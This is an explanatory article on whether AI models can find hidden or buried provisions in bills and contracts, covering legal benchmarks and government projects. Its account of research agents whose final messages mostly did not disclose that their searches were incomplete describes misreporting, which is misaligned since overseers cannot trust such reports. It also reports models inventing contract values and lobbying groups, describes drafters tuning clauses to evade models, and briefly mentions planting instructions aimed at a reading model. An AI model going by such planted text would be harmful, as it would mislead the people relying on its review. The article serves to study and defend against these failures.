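The research agents that did so badly on federal crimes date from early 2025, and a newer test suggests that the problem has shrunk but not gone away. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) gave three leading agents ten large collections and asked for every item of a certain kind. The collections included contract clauses, court opinions and medical papers, and about 5% of the items were relevant. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol found 62.8% of the relevant items, GPT-6 Astra 69.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 81.9%.

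On samples of 100 documents, half of them relevant, all three agents judged relevance correctly nearly all the time. With the large collections, however, the two OpenAI agents did not read most of the documents. They looked at a small sample, wrote rules to match words and patterns, and ran the rules over the rest. STARA also used a keyword filter, but here no model read most of what the rules let through. When one of these agents did see most of a relevant document, it returned that document 91% of the time.

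Claude Opus 5.5 usually divided the documents among dozens of smaller models, which read them in batches. This explains its higher recall but also made the search expensive. The researchers then had a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, read every document in order. It found 80.8% of the provisions, almost as many as Opus, for less than a tenth of the cost, though with more false alarms (its precision was 0.44, against 0.61 for Opus). For this kind of task, having a weak model read everything works better than having a strong model read only part.

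An agent's report on its search is a poor guide to whether the search was complete. In 184 of 200 runs, the OpenAI agents' final messages did not mention that the search was not exhaustive. In 72 of 100 runs, Opus's output included a warning that its results might be incomplete.

All three agents had very high recall on the contract clauses, which is encouraging for anyone searching a single long document. The clauses came to about 340,000 tokens in the main test, a little more than the 2025 budget bill. The researchers attribute the high recall to the collection's small size, since it roughly fits in a context window. But each clause was a separate file that an agent could judge alone, and a bill whose definitions and penalties are on different pages would be harder to search.

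### Somebody has to think of the question

Together, these tests suggest that a model reading the whole budget bill would very probably have found the ban on state AI laws if asked whether any clause restricts what states may regulate. But Greene had no reason to ask that about a bill on taxes and spending. For Section 213, the useful question would have been whether any clause lets members of Congress collect money from the government, and few people would think to ask that about a bill to end a shutdown.

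All the tests above used a list of questions written in advance. LaborBench covers the subjects that the Labor Department's lawyers chose to compare. CUAD covers the 41 kinds of clause that lawyers normally review, and none of them would have led a model to the NameDrop clause about first-born children. High recall on such a list doesn't show whether a model can find provisions outside it.

A broader question catches more relevant provisions but also returns more text to read. "Does this bill change anyone's rights?" would match a large part of any bill. A narrower question can miss a provision that has the same effect by different means, such as one that leaves a right in place but removes the money to enforce it.

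The practical compromise is for an office to have a model answer a standing list of questions about every bill. Does the bill override state law? Does it apply to past events? Does it change a definition that other laws use, or let a particular group of people sue? This list would have caught both the AI ban and Section 213, and running it would probably cost a few dollars per bill. But the office can base the list only on tricks it has seen before.

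## Can a model find a provision written to escape notice?

A drafter who wants a clause to go unnoticed can avoid the wording that a standing list of questions would catch. The reader then depends on an open search, and STARA's high recall on federal crimes doesn't show how well that will work. Researchers have tried to measure this by planting provisions for models to find. The models did badly, but most of them date from 2024 and 2025, and one of the tests measures very little.

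### Flaws that lawyers planted in real statutes

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, ran the test closest to finding a hidden provision in a bill. In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A legal zero-day is an undiscovered flaw in the law that would cause serious disruption as soon as somebody pointed it out. Sadler and Sherburn, who work for the Australian organization Good Ancestors, worry that an AI system could collect such flaws and use them to disable regulators. A legislator would want the same ability to find flaws when checking bills.

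Their main example shows how long lawyers can overlook a flaw. Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. Nobody had hidden the rule, but people didn't realize until 2017 how it combined with other countries' citizenship laws. The deputy prime minister had to resign, the government nearly lost its majority, and the crisis lasted about 18 months.

For the test, volunteer lawyers each took a law they knew well and slightly changed a clause that the rest of the law depended on. The change had to look reasonable but stop the law from working. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to write. The laws covered subjects such as telecommunications, food safety, data privacy and citizenship. Many run to hundreds of pages, so the lawyers cut them down to the sections needed to find the flaw.

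The model received the original law and the altered one. Its instructions were to act as a reviewer for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, and to look for critical failures, gaps and loopholes while ignoring typos. It had to identify the flaw and explain why it mattered. OpenAI's o3 then compared each answer with the lawyer's.

| Model | Flaws found | 95% interval | Attempts per puzzle |
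|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.00% | ±13.50 points | 10 |
| o3 | 6.67% | ±9.70 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.19% | ±5.26 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.33% | ±3.50 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.22% | ±3.35 | 10 |
| o4-mini | 1.85% | ±2.78 | 30 |

The ranking is unreliable, because the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from zero to 23.5% and covers every other model's score. The test was also small. The scores fit nine puzzles, or a multiple of nine, and with nine puzzles the top score would be 9 successes in 90 attempts. If the puzzles were all equally hard, 90 attempts would give an interval of about ±6 points. The published interval is twice as wide, so Gemini probably solved a few puzzles repeatedly and never solved the rest.

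The models had both versions of each law, so every change was visible, but they mostly failed to work out which change mattered and why. The scoring was strict, since each puzzle had one correct answer and a model got no credit for reporting a different genuine flaw. However, shortening the laws made the flaws easier to find than they would be in a full statute.

Sadler and Sherburn expect that legal experts would have done far better than the models, but they did not measure this. They describe one of the planted changes as unremarkable even to lawyers with some knowledge of the relevant law, so an ordinary lawyer might have scored poorly too. The grading seems sound, because o3, the grader, agreed with human graders on all 25 answers in a check, although it also graded its own answers in the test.

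### One definition, traced to its effect

The puzzle with the unremarkable change narrowed some definitions in a piece of technical legislation. As a result, conduct that most readers would expect to be illegal fell outside the law. The imaginary Care Homes Act can show how this works. Suppose section 2 reads:

> "Resident" means a person who lives in a care home and receives personal care there.

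A bill replaces it with:

> "Resident" means a person who lives in a care home under a care agreement with its operator and receives personal care there.

This looks like tidying up, because most people in care homes have such an agreement and the new wording still fits the everyday meaning of the word.

To see what the bill does, a reader has to find every section of the Act that uses "resident". One is section 52(b), which stops an inspector from copying a resident's medical record without consent unless a resident may be at risk. The reader then has to work out who met the old definition but doesn't meet the new one, such as a woman recovering from a broken hip in a place that a hospital has booked and paid for. She lives in the home and receives care there, but the agreement is between the hospital and the operator.

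The last step is to check whether any other rule protects her. Section 52(a) lets an inspector copy "any record kept there", so the inspector can now copy her medical file without asking. If another section requires homes to report residents' injuries, the home no longer has to report hers.

Each step is easy, but nothing in the bill points to section 52, and the third step requires the reader to imagine a person the text never mentions. A summary saying "the bill clarifies the definition of a resident" would be hard to call false, but would give readers no reason to look further.

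### Altered contracts and a model that nearly always answered yes

Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Better Call CLAUSE*. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to insert flaws into contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts, most with several flaws each. They used five types of flaw (ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, broken structure and inconsistencies), and each could conflict with either another part of the contract or the law, making ten kinds in all.

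In one example from the instructions, section 3 of a contract requires a company to store data for five years, but section 12 requires it to delete the data within two. In another, an employer's duty to provide "necessary accommodations" for disabled employees becomes a duty to provide them "as deemed appropriate", which conflicts with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Three language-technology researchers checked a quarter of the flaws and accepted 98.58% of those as real contradictions.

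In the first test, four models read altered and unaltered contracts and answered yes or no to whether each contained any discrepancy. Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Flash first, with recall above 90% for every kind of flaw in the CUAD contracts, but its accuracy on those contracts was about 48%.

A model can get high recall by answering yes to everything, so recall is more useful when compared with how often the model answers yes to unaltered contracts. That rate and the mix of altered and unaltered texts can both be calculated from accuracy, precision and recall together.

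On the CUAD contracts with ambiguities that conflict with the law, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 48.1%, a precision of 48.7% and a recall of 91.8%. These figures are possible only if about half of the contracts were altered. Out of every 100 contracts, the model answered yes to about 45 of the 49 altered ones and about 48 of the 51 unaltered ones. The last column of this table shows the same calculation for all four models.

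| Model | Accuracy | Answered yes to altered contracts | Answered yes to unaltered contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 92% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51% | 77% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 48% | 82% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore could not tell the two groups apart, and its recall was high because it answered yes almost every time. Roy Choudhury and colleagues based their ranking on a measure that combines precision and recall. On the CUAD contracts, a program that always answered yes would have scored about 66% on this measure, and no model scored higher than 65.4% on any kind of flaw.

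The bottom two rows are stranger because GPT-4o-mini answered yes far more often to the unaltered contracts than to the altered ones. Reversing all its answers would have made it right 67% of the time. A model that couldn't see the flaws at all should answer yes equally often to both groups, so the two sets of files probably differed in some other way, such as length or formatting. If so, it is hard to know what the test measured.

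The question was also a poor one, because the unaltered texts are real commercial contracts. These often contain ambiguities of their own, so "yes" may have been the right answer for many of them. Anyone who asks a model whether a long bill has any problems can expect the same uninformative "yes".

The results for the ContractNLI agreements are a little better. Gemini 2.0 Flash distinguished altered agreements from unaltered ones to some extent. For structural flaws that conflicted with another part of the agreement, it answered yes for about 94% of the altered agreements and 60% of the unaltered ones. Only about 30% of the agreements were altered, which automatically lowers precision and may explain why Roy Choudhury and colleagues considered this collection harder.

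Another test is harder to pass by guessing, because the models had to point to each flaw and explain it. Two judge models rated the explanations at around 4 out of 5 for clarity but 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. For flaws that broke a law, even the best model identified the right law less than 14% of the time. When shown a worked example, the models missed fewer of the planted flaws but also reported more flaws that nobody had planted.

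### Longer reasoning and distracting statements

In the care home example, the new definition's effect was three steps away from the change. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how models cope as the number of steps grows, using problems from American bankruptcy law. A person who goes bankrupt may use exemptions to protect some property from creditors, for example up to $4,450 of a vehicle's value. The model has to work out which state's rules apply, which exemptions cover each possession and up to what value, and how to divide the exemptions so that the debtor keeps as much as possible. A program computes the correct answers, so the scores don't depend on an AI judge.

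They tested 13 models, the newest from 2025, on problems at three levels of difficulty. On the final task, which covers the whole plan, GPT-5 scored 0.933 out of 1 at the easiest level and 0.404 at the hardest. No model scored above 0.63 on any task at the hardest level.

Performance tended to drop suddenly. Which state's rules apply depends on where the debtor lived during the 730 days before filing. The reasoning models scored almost perfectly when the debtor had lived in one place and only slightly lower with two, but every one of their scores fell by at least 0.145 when the number of places rose from three to four. Adding possessions affected the best models much less, and GPT-5's score on the final task fell by only 0.034 when the number rose from two to eight.

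Servantez and colleagues also added irrelevant or misleading statements to the debtor's story. In one problem, a spouse spends 28 days in another state on a boating course and rents a berth there, which doesn't change where the couple legally lives. A savings account is in the debtor's name but belongs to a nephew. Such statements hardly affected GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first four tasks, but they substantially hurt the performance of every reasoning model on the final task.

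This suggests that padding alone won't cause a strong model to get a simple question wrong, but that it can cause errors when the model also has to follow a long chain of rules. A drafter could lengthen that chain with extra definitions and cross-references. The evidence is indirect because the distractions were in the facts, not the law. Servantez and colleagues had also removed outside references from the statutes or written in their content, and had left out vague standards such as "reasonably necessary", though real statutes contain both.

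### How far newer models may have moved

No one seems to have published a rerun of Legal Zero-Days on newer models, so progress has to be judged from other tests, some of which are almost useless for this purpose. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 88.56%, on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a ranking of models on short legal reasoning tasks. The six models in the Legal Zero-Days test score between 79% and 84% in the same ranking, yet they found at most a tenth of the planted flaws. A few more points on LegalBench are therefore little evidence of improvement at the harder skill.

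The research benchmark by Drozdov and colleagues is more informative. The best score was 42.9% when they first published it. By August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 55.29%, although the online version appears to use fewer questions. With partial credit for incomplete answers, the same model scored 90.58%.

Questions that required reconciling several authorities were the hardest. Across all models, 20.7% of the answers to them passed, compared with 28.4% for all questions, and every model did worse on them than on the rest. Tracing a changed definition through a statute takes a similar skill. But each question specifies what to research, and none requires finding a provision that somebody has tried to hide.

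Some newer evidence concerns loopholes, the gaps between what a rule says and what its writers intended. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 sets of real rules whose loopholes people had found and officials had later closed, including a US rule on share trading. They removed the fixes, put simplified versions into a simulation, and trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to get the best outcome it could.

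Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered 61.25% of the ones that officials had closed, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched one of them. Sampling many answers from the untrained model found 53.75%. Both rediscovery rates are much higher than 10%, and they show that a model can reason from a rule to an effect that its authors missed. The task was easier than reading a bill in some ways, though. The rules were short, the simulation rewarded the model when it found something, which doesn't happen when someone reads a bill, and the model may have read about some of the loopholes in training.

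Current models would very probably score above 10% on Sadler and Sherburn's puzzles, but these scores don't show whether they would find 30% of the flaws or 90%.

### When drafters expect a machine reader

The lawyers who wrote the puzzles wanted each change to look reasonable to a person, and as far as their method shows, they did not check whether a model would notice it. A drafter who expects the other side to use a model can give the draft to several public models, ask each one whether anything in it is unusual, and reword the clause until none mentions it. Each attempt costs very little, and the other side never sees the versions that failed.

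The CLAUSE project shows how somebody could automate this. One model wrote the flaws, and a second kept only those that were clear contradictions. A drafter would instead keep the flaws that the second model missed. Roy Choudhury and colleagues recognized the danger and ask people who want the data to explain their research purpose.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the system added a rule to close each loophole the model found, and the model moved on to subtler ones. If a detection tool took the place of the new rules, the same kind of training might produce wording that the tool does not flag. None of these studies measured how often that would work on a real contract or bill.

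In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), law professors Arbel and Becher warned that sophisticated companies could exploit smart readers, their term for language models that read contracts, disclosures and privacy policies for people. They wrote that these tools can simplify the language, adapt the explanation to the reader, interpret terms, and rank contracts by quality. A review in Jotwell quotes their description of an adversarial attack as "a method of exploiting the statistical nature of machine learning models". Their shorter essay, *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, adds that the legal system is poorly equipped to detect or deter such manipulation.

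They also warn, perhaps more importantly, that judges and policymakers might relax consumer protections too early on the assumption that people now have help with reading. If a company's clause then got past a customer's model, the customer would miss it and the court would be less willing to excuse her for missing it.

In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, the contracts scholar David Hoffman expects companies to test their contracts against customers' AI tools, though he is more interested in disputes after signing. He thinks this could lead to longer contracts that spell everything out, but that companies are more likely to combine vaguer grounds for refusing a claim, such as "in the landlord's reasonable judgment", with strict procedural conditions, such as short deadlines for giving notice. They will prefer vaguer grounds because a model can easily attack a precise exclusion.

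If Hoffman is right, the result would also be harder to notice before signing, because "reasonable judgment" is an ordinary phrase and a deadline for notice is a routine term. A model that looks for unusual clauses could miss both, even if together they let the company reject most claims. Hoffman's claim is a forecast, which he supports with news stories and argument rather than data on contracts.

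A drafter could also include text addressed to the model, so any tool that reads a document from the other side should analyze the text and never follow instructions in it.

### Shared blind spots

A drafter doesn't need to know which model the reader will use if the leading models make the same mistakes. The best evidence that they do comes from *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026), which studied whether models could help courts supply terms that a contract leaves out. Arbel and Hoffman collected 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed with US regulators in 2026, and removed one important clause from each. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, received the rest of the contract and a short description of a dispute, then chose among four accounts of what the parties had agreed.

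The models were right 87% of the time, but all six failed on the same five contracts. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all six failing on any one contract would have been about five in a million. On two of the five contracts, all six chose the same wrong answer. The overlap between two models' errors averaged 0.54 across pairs, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means both models fail on exactly the same contracts.

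Each of the five hidden clauses reversed the usual rule. One licence, for example, let the licensee pass its rights on to anybody without the owner's consent, which such contracts normally require. Across all 119 contracts, the models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual rule and 59.8% of the time when it didn't. Arbel and Hoffman treat these figures as suggestive because a model classified the clauses as usual or unusual.

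The models were predicting a clause they could not see. Noticing an odd clause on the page should be easier, but a strong expectation can also affect reading, as it seems to have done with the traffic offence in Demir and Canbaz's test. A drafter could exploit this by reversing a usual rule in a sentence that otherwise closely follows the standard wording.

### What readers can do about it

The reader's main advantage is that a change to existing law is visible to anyone who has both versions. Once somebody has merged the amendments into the current text, comparison software can list every altered word, however bland. Software can also list each section that uses an altered definition. A model can then answer the narrow question of who each of those sections covered before and who it covers now.

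This turns an open search into a directed one, because the questions come from the text and the reader doesn't have to think of them. For the Care Homes Act, it would lead straight to section 52(b). None of these studies tested the procedure, but OpenExempt gives it some support. Models usually did better on later steps when they received correct answers to earlier ones, although four of the six reasoning models did worse on one task with this help.

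Comparison is less useful for wholly new text, such as the ban on state AI laws, because every word is an addition. Comparison also requires time to merge the amendments.

For contracts, the equivalent is comparison with standard terms, one of the uses that Arbel and Becher had in mind. A reader's tool based on Arbel and Hoffman's method could hide each clause in turn, have a model predict it from the rest of the contract, and flag the clauses where the prediction was wrong. If their results carried over, the tool would flag about 40% of the unusual clauses and 6% of the ordinary ones. That is far from certain, because their models chose among four prepared answers. Even a 6% rate would produce many false alarms in a contract with hundreds of clauses. Comparison with standard terms also can't catch a harsh clause that a whole industry uses.

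Repeated attempts help less than one might expect, because they don't help with a flaw that the model consistently misses. If a model had an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt, ten attempts would find it 65% of the time, but Gemini's successes on the Legal Zero-Days puzzles were probably concentrated in a few of them.

Consistency between passes can also be misleading, as it was in the test on confidentiality agreements. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, Llama 3.3 listed every ambiguity it could find in 20 Greek laws. It flagged 312, about 16 per law, most often for vague wording such as "reasonable timeframe". When the researchers repeated the search three times on five of the laws, each category's share of the total varied by no more than three percentage points. But the model could have flagged different passages each time and still produced similar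 shares. Asking a different question on each pass is likely to find more than repeating the same one.

Using several models has a similar limit, but errors that correlate at 0.54 still differ often enough for a second model to catch some of what the first one misses. A drafter also has to get a provision past all the models instead of one. Arbel and Hoffman recommend closer scrutiny when models disagree, and they warn that agreement is not conclusive when the terms are unconventional. A reader looking for buried provisions can therefore check the text itself whenever the models differ.

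Readers also get better tools after the parties sign or the legislature votes, when the wording is already final. A tenant can run next year's model on her lease before she renews it. Legislators benefit less, because a clause only has to escape the models available before the vote, and repealing it afterwards can take months, as it did with Section 213.

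## What has happened when governments used models to read legal texts?

Governments began using models to read contracts, city codes and bills before anyone had good measurements of how well models read them. Each project's results depended mostly on what officials asked the model to do, how much text they gave it and who checked the answers.

| Project | Task | Text the model received | Who checked |
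|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Veterans Affairs, 2025 | Pick out contracts to cancel | The first 10,000 characters of each contract | Department staff |
| San Francisco, 2025–2026 | List every report that city law requires | The city's codes, in pieces | City lawyers and departments, then the Board of Supervisors |
| Congressional Research Service, tests reported in 2026 | Summarize about 1,000 bills | Unclear | The service's staff |
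| House of Representatives offices, 2026 | Draft bills and amendments | Whatever a staffer typed or pasted in | The House's drafting lawyers |

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had about 76,000 contracts. On 17 March Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, began work there for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. By his second day he had used AI to help write a program to sort the contracts. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing.

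The program used an older OpenAI model because the department already had a contract for it. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words, and read them twice, first to extract basic facts such as the contract number and total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could do without.

In the first reading, the model listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica explains that the program sometimes gave the model an outdated version of a contract, and the model sometimes copied an unrelated number from the page. The department didn't need a model for this step, because a public database already held the correct values. The mistake should also have been easy to notice, since more than a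 thousand identical values would stand out in a list sorted by value.

The second reading went wrong for a different reason. Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag "soft services" and work that the department's own staff could do. He didn't define "core medical/benefits" or explain what made a consultant necessary. The model also had to judge whether prices were reasonable without information on what such services normally cost. It flagged contracts for office internet connections because they were "multiple layers removed" from patient care. It described one billing contract as essential and flagged that too. It put more than 500 contracts on the list because it judged that staff could take over the work, although Lavingia admitted that a hiring freeze kept the department from recruiting anyone to do it.

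In one case the model entered "not found" for every fact it was supposed to extract, treated the contract as one for administrative support, and flagged it. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. Similarly, in Demir's test of legal citations, models often chose a wrong ruling when the right answer was that none fitted.

The model also missed relevant details because it read only the opening pages of each contract. It was instructed to flag contracts connected with diversity programs, but it flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such details rarely appear in a contract's first few pages. The model would have missed a clause on page 40 about any other subject for the same reason.

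The program put more than 2,000 contracts on its list. Lavingia said he gave the list to department employees, who corrected the wrong values, and that no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. Pete Kasperowicz, the department's press secretary, said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. He also said the department would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan.

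It is hard to tell how thorough those reviews were. Employees told ProPublica that when DOGE chose contracts to cancel earlier in the year, they sometimes had only a few hours to defend one. An email from that time limited each defence to 255 characters. Both accounts predate Lavingia's program, so they show the conditions reviewers worked under but not what happened to his list. Still, a reviewer with a few hours and 255 characters could do little to correct the mistakes of a model that had read only the beginning of a contract.

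The department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica matched at least two dozen of them to the program's list, including one for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research. A match doesn't prove that the program caused the cancellation, because the department was reviewing all its contracts. Officials declined to give details, so outsiders could not investigate much further. ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate. The senators wrote that a list of cancelled contracts the department had shared in May was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

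Lavingia also published a version of the code, and contractors wrote to ask him why they had lost work or how to avoid losing it. He saw this as a benefit of transparency. Publishing the code also gave contractors a reason to mention patient care on page one of their contracts, which would have protected a wasteful contract as effectively as a useful one.

### San Francisco's reporting rules

San Francisco asked a model a much easier question, about the city laws that require departments to write regular reports. Some of these requirements have outlived their purpose, and such reports can take a lot of staff time. Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025) gives the example of a federal report on the Social Security Administration's printing operations, which took 95 employees more than four months.

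The San Francisco City Attorney's Office worked with Stanford RegLab to find every report that the city's codes required. They used STARA, a RegLab system that attaches definitions and headings to each piece of a legal code before a model reads it. The city's lawyers checked the results by hand and asked departments which reports were obsolete, duplicative or unnecessary. In June 2025 the office announced an ordinance to delete or consolidate 174 reports, or 36% of the requirements that the city could amend, which implies about 480 such requirements (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, 2025). RegLab describes the figure as 36% of all reporting obligations, but the city's narrower wording is probably accurate.

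The model in this project only had to identify whether a passage required a report, and people decided whether the report was worth keeping. At Veterans Affairs the model did both jobs, and its worst mistakes came from judging what was worth keeping.

STARA's errors would also have done less harm than errors in a search for hidden clauses. If STARA missed a reporting rule, the department would have gone on writing the report as before. If it flagged a passage that required no report, the lawyers could see that by reading it. But when a legislator relies on a model to find hidden clauses in a bill, a clause the model misses can become law.

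The human part of the process also had a weakness, because departments have an obvious reason to call the reports they must write unnecessary, and the people who read those reports had less say at that stage. The San Francisco Public Press reported criticism of the lack of public involvement. Opponents accepted that the code needed tidying and that some changes did only that, such as removing references to departments that no longer exist. But the ordinance also reduced the number of current reports and how often departments had to write them.

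The ordinance was 362 pages long by the time the Board of Supervisors debated it. In June 2026, Supervisor Myrna Melgar supported its aim and thought most of the changes were harmless, but she wanted the board to look harder at some of them (Mission Local, 2026). For example, she raised the question of whether the city should keep monitoring equal pay for women. In July the board passed the ordinance 7 to 4, over objections that it was too broad for a single vote and that it changed reporting rules about surveillance (Mission Local, 2026).

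A project to clean up the law produced a long ordinance on a dull subject, in which a change to surveillance reporting could easily have gone unnoticed. The ordinance gave readers more help than Section 213 did. Its official title begins *Streamlining Reporting Requirements and Other Code Cleanup* and then lists the subjects it affects, including the value of city-owned land and the representation of women on city property. The supervisors also had a year to read it. Their objections were about which reports the city should keep, and a more accurate model would not have settled that.

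### The official summaries of bills

Twelve people at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, write the bill summaries on Congress.gov. By May 2026, members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress, FedScoop reported, or nearly 1,200 per summary writer. Thousands of bills have no summary or get one late, according to *Mix and Match*, an issue of the First Branch Forecast newsletter about Congress.

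Robert Newlen, then the service's interim director, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the service was working on five models to help with a "huge backlog", FedScoop reported. That July the Committee on House Administration (2024) noted that many AI experiments at the Library of Congress, the service's parent body, were not yet good enough to put into use.

Karen Donfried, Newlen's successor, gave the results at a hearing on 25 June 2026. The service had used six AI products to produce 3,000 summaries of about 1,000 bills, and its staff checked them for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that less than 3% were good enough to publish.

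Current models nevertheless score high in the *Thomson* test suite, which grades summaries of bills from Congress against the service's own, but the service tested much older products. Donfried's written testimony dates the tests to the 2024 fiscal year, which ended in September 2024, and the staff used free versions. The service also asked whether each summary was fit to publish, whereas the test suite gives partial credit. Donfried explained that an official summary has to say how a bill would change existing law, which is hard for a model that has only the bill.

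The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a leading model could do in late 2026. First Branch Forecast complained that Donfried had said little about how the service ran the tests, and asked whether newer tools would do better. It would also help to know why the summaries failed. A summary that invented a clause and one that used loaded language would both count as failures, but only the first would mislead a reader about what the bill says.

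Donfried told the committee that she was not confident in AI's accuracy and preferred that members bring questions to her staff, according to the Committee on House Administration. The service now plans to use AI for smaller tasks, such as identifying which bills are about to reach the floor so that analysts can summarize those first. In the 2027 fiscal year, it will test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot.

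Faster writing would not have helped with Section 213, which the House voted on within days of it being added. First Branch Forecast reports that the service sometimes waits for the Government Publishing Office to publish a text before starting, even when a committee has already posted it, and that this can delay its work by hours, days or weeks.

The service already has another kind of software that might help more, the Text Analysis Program, which House staff can also use. It finds passages that several bills share, so a staffer could check whether a section of a huge bill had appeared before as a bill of its own. If it had, she could then find the earlier debate and the names of people who opposed it. If the program found no earlier version, that might mean no committee had ever examined the text.

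### Tools that staff built for themselves

Some congressional offices have begun using models without waiting for the service. Representative Keith Self's staff built a tool that summarizes new bills, suggests floor strategies and drafts a statement of a bill's regulatory impact. According to the Committee on House Administration, its chairman, Bryan Steil, praised the tool as an example of responsible adoption in his opening remarks at the June hearing. He said that each analysis cost less than a dollar but did not say how often the analyses were wrong.

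Zachary Florman, a communications director for a California Democrat, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to build a website called The Capitol Wire in his own time. The site checks the websites of the House clerk and the majority leader for updates, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). For each bill, it provides a summary, arguments on both sides and page numbers for checking the claims. It also flags self-executing rules, under which a vote to begin debate on a bill automatically adopts a change to it. Members can miss these changes because they don't vote on them separately.

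This is a sensible design. Including arguments for and against reduces the risk that one side's framing will dominate, and the page numbers make false claims easy to catch. But the page numbers don't help a reader find a clause that the summary left out. The alert about self-executing rules partly makes up for this, because it concerns how a change got into the bill and doesn't require a model to identify the change as important. Florman warns that AI is not always accurate and should not replace staff.

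State legislators have fewer staff to replace. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where members have no full-time staff, uses AI for research, speeches and writing bills, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports. Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House, uses language models to summarize bills and explain them to the public, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*

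Priestley also uses a model to check what lobbyists say during committee hearings. "I've actually caught lobbyists in lies," she told The Economist (2026). This use suits a model better than open search, because the model only has to test the lobbyist's claim. Another person interviewed for the same article sometimes runs a prompt ten or even a hundred times to find the right answer. Repetition can still miss errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did with confidentiality agreements.

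A legislator who has access to a chatbot may not use it to read bills. Mike Flood, the Nebraska Republican who voted for the 2025 budget bill without knowing about its clause on court orders, consulted one while working on a housing bill in 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he asked it where private equity firms were buying up family homes.

### Bill trackers and invented lobbyists

Many people follow legislation through commercial tracking services, some of which now publish summaries written by models. One such service, BillTrack50, generates its summaries from each bill's title, its text, and the state's summary, if there is one (Rogers, 2024). It has summarized every bill from sessions active in 2017 or later, and makes a new summary whenever a new version of a bill appears. Rogers writes that the company tested the summaries extensively and was very pleased with them, but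 that it cannot guarantee they are complete and customers should still read the bills that matter to them.

Giving the model the title and the state's summary as well as the text probably makes the results more readable, but it also means the model reads the sponsor's description of the bill before the clauses. If the state's summary leaves out a clause, the model may be more likely to leave it out too. Updating the model's summary for each version of the bill keeps it current, but a late insertion will show up only if the model treats it as important enough to mention. Otherwise a customer will see two nearly identical summaries and may assume that nothing has changed.

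Customers of a service like this can't easily tell whether a summary is short because the bill is short or because the tool left something out. They can more easily catch an invented fact, if they think to check it. Politico's journalists tested the company's AI tool, which wrote reports on policy questions, by asking about groups that don't exist. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which cited the news site Semafor, the tool wrote that the Basket Weavers Guild was pressing a House committee for stronger data privacy protections. It also described lobbying by the League of Left-Handed Plumbers on a bill about taxes on tips.

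The account is secondhand, and the testers chose absurd names to make a point. But the failure matches what Das and colleagues found when questions about the GDPR contained a false assumption. A subscriber who asks who lobbied for a clause in a bill may also be assuming something false, and she is less likely to notice that the answer is wrong if the group in her question sounds real.

Politico's editorial union complained that the tool broke contract terms requiring AI to follow journalistic ethics and involve human oversight. Its members printed the fabricated reports and posted them around the newsroom.

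### Bills that chatbots helped to write

Models are also changing the texts that legislators have to read. In June 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, submitted an amendment to the annual defense bill with a summary that began with garbled text, a time of day and the words "Claude responded". A staffer had copied the chatbot's answer into the public record without removing this text. Luna replied that most staff use AI. The mistake was harmless, but nobody in the office seems to have read the first line of the summary before submitting it.

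The House's drafting lawyers worry more about the bills themselves. On 17 August 2026, Owen Dahlkamp reported for Politico that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills. He had interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. A person who had advised the office said that fixing such a draft took longer than writing one from scratch (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*).

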